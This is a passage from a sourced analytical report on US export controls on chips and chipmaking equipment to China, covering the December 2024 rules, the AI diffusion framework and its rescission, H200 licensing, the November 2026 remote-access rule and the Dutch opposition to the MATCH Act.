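Many of the relevant machines come from outside the United States, so BIS wrote two new foreign direct product rules. One covers certain chipmaking machines bound for China, whoever makes them, if they depend on American technology. The other covers a wider range of equipment bound for companies that BIS has marked "footnote 5" on the Entity List. A foreign machine can fall under either rule just because it contains a chip made with American technology, and nearly all modern machines do. Companies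 had until 31 December to comply with the footnote 5 restrictions, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024).

At the same time, BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List. They included the chipmaking equipment companies Naura, Piotech and ACM Research, according to Silicon UK's *US Announces New Export Controls On China’s Chip Sector*. Others were chip factories and investment companies. Axelrod, the head of export enforcement, said the purpose was to stop Chinese companies from using American technology "to indigenously produce advanced semiconductors", MeriTalk reported.

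This appears to contradict the department's suggestion, two weeks later, that selling to China can discourage indigenization. The two can both hold, because selling China finished chips weakens demand for Chinese ones, and refusing to sell it chipmaking machines makes Chinese chips harder to produce. But a Chinese factory that can no longer buy a foreign machine has good reason to buy from Naura, which then gains the customers and experience it needs to improve. BIS tried to limit this by cutting off Naura's American parts as well. Whether that works depends on how quickly the company can replace them.

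Japan and the Netherlands received exemptions from the new controls on foreign-made tools. In exchange, they were expected to announce related controls within days or weeks, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). Estevez had offered allies a similar bargain in 2022. The arrangement fit Graves's earlier condition that a coalition should make things easier for its members, since Dutch and Japanese companies would answer to their own governments rather than to Washington. It also made the effect of the rules depend partly on two governments whose earlier controls had not exactly matched the American ones.

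### How industry, analysts and China responded

Markets rose at first on media reports that the rules were light. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* argued that a close reading showed otherwise, and that the rules' foreign reach and Entity List additions were together a powerful measure against the two companies at the centre of Beijing's drive for self-reliance, Huawei and China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC.

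ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo* was more critical. Its commentators compared the controls to removing puzzle pieces one at a time, which gives China a chance to replace each piece before the next one goes. They also thought the administration trusted complicated rules too much. The first criticism is serious for a policy of delay, because controls that arrive in stages give notice of what may come next. Fortnam (2024), in *New controls to deter China’s chip advancements include extraterritorial measures*, called the update "long-awaited". Chinese buyers had therefore had time to stock up, although BIS had refused to delay its 2023 rules by six months in order to prevent stockpiling.

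Companies had until 31 January 2025 to send the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) their formal comments. BIS later moved the deadline to 14 March in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). By then Graves and the other officials responsible had left.

China responded almost at once by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and restricting graphite, Holland & Knight reported. Gallium and germanium are used in specialised chips and optical equipment, and antimony in ammunition. In July 2023, China had also responded to American-led chip controls by imposing export controls on minerals used to make semiconductors. Combs (2025) described this to a congressional commission as a pattern of retaliation that China intends to be tit-for-tat in both symbolism and material effect.

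The mineral ban exposed a gap in the argument for using choke points. Graves had warned in 2022 about weaknesses in American supply chains, and the department's December fact sheet mentions its work to find new sources of critical minerals. But neither his 2024 speeches nor the strategy's discussion of chip controls includes Chinese retaliation among the drawbacks of those controls. Each new control may still be worthwhile, but its drawbacks include losing access to what China withholds in return.

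### Graves after the rules

Graves had a good opportunity to discuss the rules on 16 December, when he appeared at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The CNAS announcement, *Deputy Secretary of Commerce Don Graves* (2024), lists export controls, semiconductors and AI among the Commerce Department's responsibilities. The department's own account, *Deputy Secretary Graves Spotlights Commerce Department’s Growing National Security Role*, quotes him only on the new strategy and does not mention the rules. CNAS posted a recording of the event, and a week later released a 48-minute podcast with Graves and the same interviewer, Emily Kilcrease. No transcript or report of his answers has been found for either, so it is unclear whether he addressed the December rules. No other public comment by him on the rules has been found.

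At the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas on 8 January 2025, Graves said many people had asked why the department published the strategy just before a change of government. He said it was to give future administrations and the department's career staff "the roadmap", according to Miller (2025), in *Despite looming transition, Commerce seeks wider role in US tech, AI strategy*.

That day he also gave an interview to the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily. Li (2025), in *CES*, quoted him as saying that protecting national security "remains essential" but that people too often overlooked "the opportunities for partnership". He suggested that American and Chinese companies could work together on climate change and the two countries could develop global technical standards. The newspaper had an interest in printing his friendlier remarks, but they are consistent with what he had told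 the exporters in March about the two countries' reliance on each other. The published interview includes no remarks from him about chips.

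## The AI diffusion framework and the controls after Graves left office

On 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration ended, BIS announced the AI diffusion framework, its most ambitious rule on AI chips. Earlier rules had concentrated on China and on places from which chips might reach it, but the framework set licence terms for the whole world. Raimondo and Estevez made the department's case for it. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) quotes both of them, as well as Sullivan and Matthew Borman, the acting assistant secretary for export administration, but not Graves. No public remark by Graves on the framework has turned up, and it is unclear whether he has spoken about chip controls since leaving office.

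BIS extended its controls far beyond China because its earlier rules had not stopped Chinese companies from renting chips in foreign data centres. A company such as Huawei could also get a third party to buy restricted chips for it, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*.

### How the framework rationed chips

The framework put every country in one of three groups.

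| Group | Members | Terms for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the UK | Effectively no restrictions for companies based in these countries |
| Second | Most of the world, including the United Arab Emirates | Small orders free; licences for larger ones, up to a national cap |
| Third | China and other countries under a US arms embargo | Presumption of denial, as before |

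Each year, a buyer in the second group could import chips with a combined total processing performance of up to 26.9 million without a licence. The White House equated this with about 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. That works out at roughly 15,800 per chip, the score of Nvidia's H100. Orders within this limit did not count towards the national cap.

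BIS would presume approval for larger orders until the country reached its cap, then refuse them. Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies* put the cap at 50,000 advanced chips per country. A government could double its cap by aligning its export controls, clean energy and technology security policies with those of the United States.

Data-centre operators could avoid the cap by getting BIS's approval in advance. A "universal" approval, open to companies based in the first group, let an operator build almost anywhere but limited how it spread its chips across countries. An American operator with a million controlled chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and at least 750,000 in the first group as a whole. It could have placed no more than 70,000 in any one country outside that group. A "national" approval was open to companies based anywhere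 except the third group, and allowed each company up to about 320,000 chips in each country through 2027. BIS set those amounts one generation behind what it thought a developer would need to train the most advanced models.

The framework also controlled model weights for the first time. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. BIS required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, and would deny applications by default. Companies based in the first group could still send weights to most countries for their own use. The framework exempted models with published weights and closed models less capable than the best of those.

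### The objections and the replies

Raimondo told reporters that adversaries could use AI to run nuclear simulations, develop biological weapons and advance their militaries. A senior White House official added that "every minute counts" because American models were six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones.

On the day of the framework's release, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, called it a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret and without proper legislative review", according to The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. Raimondo pointed to an "extraordinary" comment period of 120 days and a year for companies to comply with the new standards, particularly for data centres. This gave companies time to adapt and the next administration time to change the rule. The comment period did not address the complaint about secrecy, because BIS invited comments after writing the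 rule.

Nvidia also said the framework would restrict ordinary computing, and a source at the company told The National that it would cover chips used for gaming, health care and scientific research. The White House official pointed to the exemption for small orders, saying that many countries had waited a long time for licences to buy "64 chips or, you know, 2,000 chips" and that small buyers would no longer need a licence. This is a good answer for a hospital or a university, although an order of 2,000 H100s would have exceeded the exemption.

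It is a weaker answer for a government that wants large data centres of its own. The Nvidia source cited the United Arab Emirates, an American ally in the second group. The first group also left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members, and EU officials feared the rule would limit their access to chips. BIS replied that countries and companies willing to accept security conditions would get access. But Sullivan said the aim was to keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and "closely allied countries", so the limits on the second group were deliberate.

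Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington policy group, argued that pressing countries to choose between the United States and China would alienate partners and strengthen China. TechNet, an association of technology executives, later warned Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, that the rule would cede markets to China. The risk depended on whether China could supply the chips that America withheld.

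At CSIS the day after the announcement, someone asked Estevez whether the controls were speeding up China's efforts to replace American technology. He said China's drive for indigenization "has nothing to do with export controls", and that the controls only made it harder. He added that he would rather see China spend money on a chip industry than on missiles. His answer is hard to reconcile with the department's concession a month earlier that some sales could slow indigenization. If they could, stopping them can presumably speed it up, at least for some products.

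### From the rescission to the H200

On 13 May 2025, two days before the framework's licence requirements were due to apply, BIS announced that it would not enforce them and would formally rescind the rule. It also warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI processors anywhere in the world would violate US export controls, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). BIS promised a replacement rule, and the Commerce Department later confirmed that it wanted large buyers of AI chips to invest in American AI infrastructure, as Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reported. But Holland & Knight (2026) found that no replacement had appeared by June 2026.

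Meanwhile, companies could not be sure which parts of the framework still applied. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that, under a 2023 rule, suppliers still needed a licence to sell chips to China-based companies anywhere in the world. BIS did not require data centres to stop using chips they had already received without the right licence, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*.

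Policy on direct sales to China changed more than once. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, the processor Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 limits. Three months later it assured Nvidia that shipments could resume, Becher reported in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Current and former officials told The Wire China for *Walling Off China* (2025) that export controls had taken second place to trade negotiations. Specialists were leaving the Commerce Department, and tens of thousands of licence applications were stuck. The backlog also kept chips and tools from Chinese companies, although no one had decided to use it that way.

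In December 2025, Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has the computing power of an H100 and faster memory. Its total processing performance is about 15,800, more than six times that of the H20.

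BIS put the change into its regulations on 15 January 2026. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would consider applications for China case by case if the chip had a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An exporter had to show, among other things, that:

- sales to China would not delay any American customer's order
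- shipments to China would not exceed half of what it had shipped to American customers
- the Chinese buyer would screen its own users
- an independent American laboratory had tested the chips

Most of these conditions protect American supply or check what is being sold. BIS said they were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Kendler and Sullivan had wanted the largest possible American lead, a much stricter aim.

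The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing figures in November. From December 2025 through May 2026, the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Seventeen second-group countries together could not have bought that many under the basic caps in Biden's framework. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, Estevez's successor at BIS, had pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

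Far fewer chips arrived than had been approved. The committee's records, dated 11 May, describe the transactions as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July, Kessler told the same committee that the quantity shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). One reason was that China had begun to ration the imports itself. In August, James reported that deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent had gone ahead, but that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). That requirement conflicted with the American rule, which eased licensing only for chips going to China and kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations abroad.

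Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia's forecasts no longer include such sales.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

While Washington was loosening restrictions on direct sales, Chinese companies continued to rent American chips abroad. One supplier, Megaspeed International, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. The diffusion framework had been designed to narrow this loophole, among others.

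BIS restricted remote access to advanced chips with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance of 12 million, equal to about 760 H200s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's work between sites. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

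The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for many American companies' operations there. It makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories such as TSMC's. It finally removes most of the diffusion framework from the regulations, including the controls on model weights. BIS had never enforced those controls, and as of December 2026 nothing has replaced them. The rule addresses the rental problem by basing controls on who uses a data centre, without setting a quota for each country.

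Under Biden, the Commerce Department had been the public face of the controls, but BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this rule and directed its release. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official at the Council on Foreign Relations, told The Wall Street Journal that this was "unprecedented" and showed that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said that Commerce had stood in the way of action on Megaspeed for months.

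Nvidia came under pressure at the same time. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. On 30 November the company said it would require the cloud providers that rent out its chips to verify their users' identity and location, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee three days later.

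### The Dutch against the MATCH Act

The argument over ASML's DUV machines, which had surfaced during Graves's 2022 visit, returned with a harsher proposal, a bill in Congress called the MATCH Act. It would press allied governments to match US controls on chipmaking equipment or face US restrictions. They would have 150 days, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). The bill would extend the controls to all of ASML's immersion DUV machines and stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers. Chip factories depend on servicing to keep their machines running, so a ban would reduce the output of plants China has already built.

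The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June 2026 to lobby against the bill. In a Bloomberg interview carried by The Star as *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026), he said it was "exceptional" for him to take such concerns to Congress, but that the stakes for his country might be very high. American officials told Bloomberg anonymously that there were indications ASML was not acting in good faith, and cited exports of equipment related to EUV. They refused to provide evidence, and ASML denied the accusation, DutchNews.nl (2026) reported.

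By late November, the bill's supporters planned to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress was expected to consider in December. Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). Dutch MPs then wrote to Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it was meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). In early December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

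The 2023 agreement let the Dutch write their own rule and avoid naming China. Under the MATCH Act, the Dutch would still issue their own rule, but Washington would set its content and a deadline. This is very different from the accommodating coalition Graves described in 2022.

### Did the controls delay China?

Under the department's strategy, the usual measure of success had been delay and added cost. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 covers chips, machines and AI models, but little of it directly concerns weapons.

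The best sign of a real constraint is the demand for American chips. Companies would hardly have applied to sell China 3.4 million processors if Chinese ones were as good and as plentiful, though the figure probably overstates demand because it counts applications rather than orders. Chinese companies' use of rented data centres abroad is another sign, since renting through an intermediary in Southeast Asia is a roundabout way to get computing power that American companies can simply buy.

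Smuggling weakens the case. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If each chip and its share of the server and cooling uses 1 to 2 kilowatts, that is between 750,000 and 1.5 million chips, comparable to the total Washington approved in those six months. Estimates of smuggling are uncertain, and this one is second-hand. If it is roughly right, China has faced higher costs and less reliable supply but has not come close to being cut off.

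McGuire and Bessent blamed the gaps on the Commerce Department's reluctance to act, which suggests that better enforcement could still make the controls work. The same facts can support a more pessimistic view. Every round of rules since 2022 has had to close a route that the previous one left open, and CSIS's analysis predicted that some loopholes would remain even under the diffusion framework, which was far broader than anything now in force.

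Despite the equipment controls, China is still a large customer for the ASML machines that remain legal to sell there. It accounted for 19% of ASML's system sales in the first quarter of 2026, down from 36% in the quarter before, and ASML expects about 20% for the year. Both 2026 figures are higher than China's share of ASML's revenue in 2021, before the American rules, though share of system sales and share of revenue are slightly different measures. The MATCH Act's supporters see these sales as a reason to widen the controls. The sales are also why the Dutch would lose more from wider controls now than in 2022.

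The gap between American and Chinese AI models is a poor test of the controls. In January 2025 the White House estimated the gap at six to 18 months, a range so wide that the controls could have set China back most of a year without moving the gap outside it. The gap depends on talent, research and spending in both countries as well as chips.

The remaining argument is that selling weaker chips would slow China's efforts to make its own. Huang urged Trump to allow some direct sales, arguing that American companies competing abroad would help hold back their Chinese rivals. This resembles the strategy's concession about "less advanced" technology, but the department never said that AI chips qualified, and the H200 would have been far above the limits its officials defended.

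The results of the H200 sales have so far been discouraging. James reported that domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market by the time the H200 arrived. Their market share does not prove that they are good, because both governments were restricting the competition. But China's import licences kept part of the market for domestic suppliers even when Washington was willing to sell, which weakens Huang's argument because it assumes that Chinese companies are free to buy American chips. This supports Estevez's view that China would have pursued self-reliance anyway. It does not show whether the controls sped up that effort, because Chinese chip designers had already had almost four years of reduced American competition by then.
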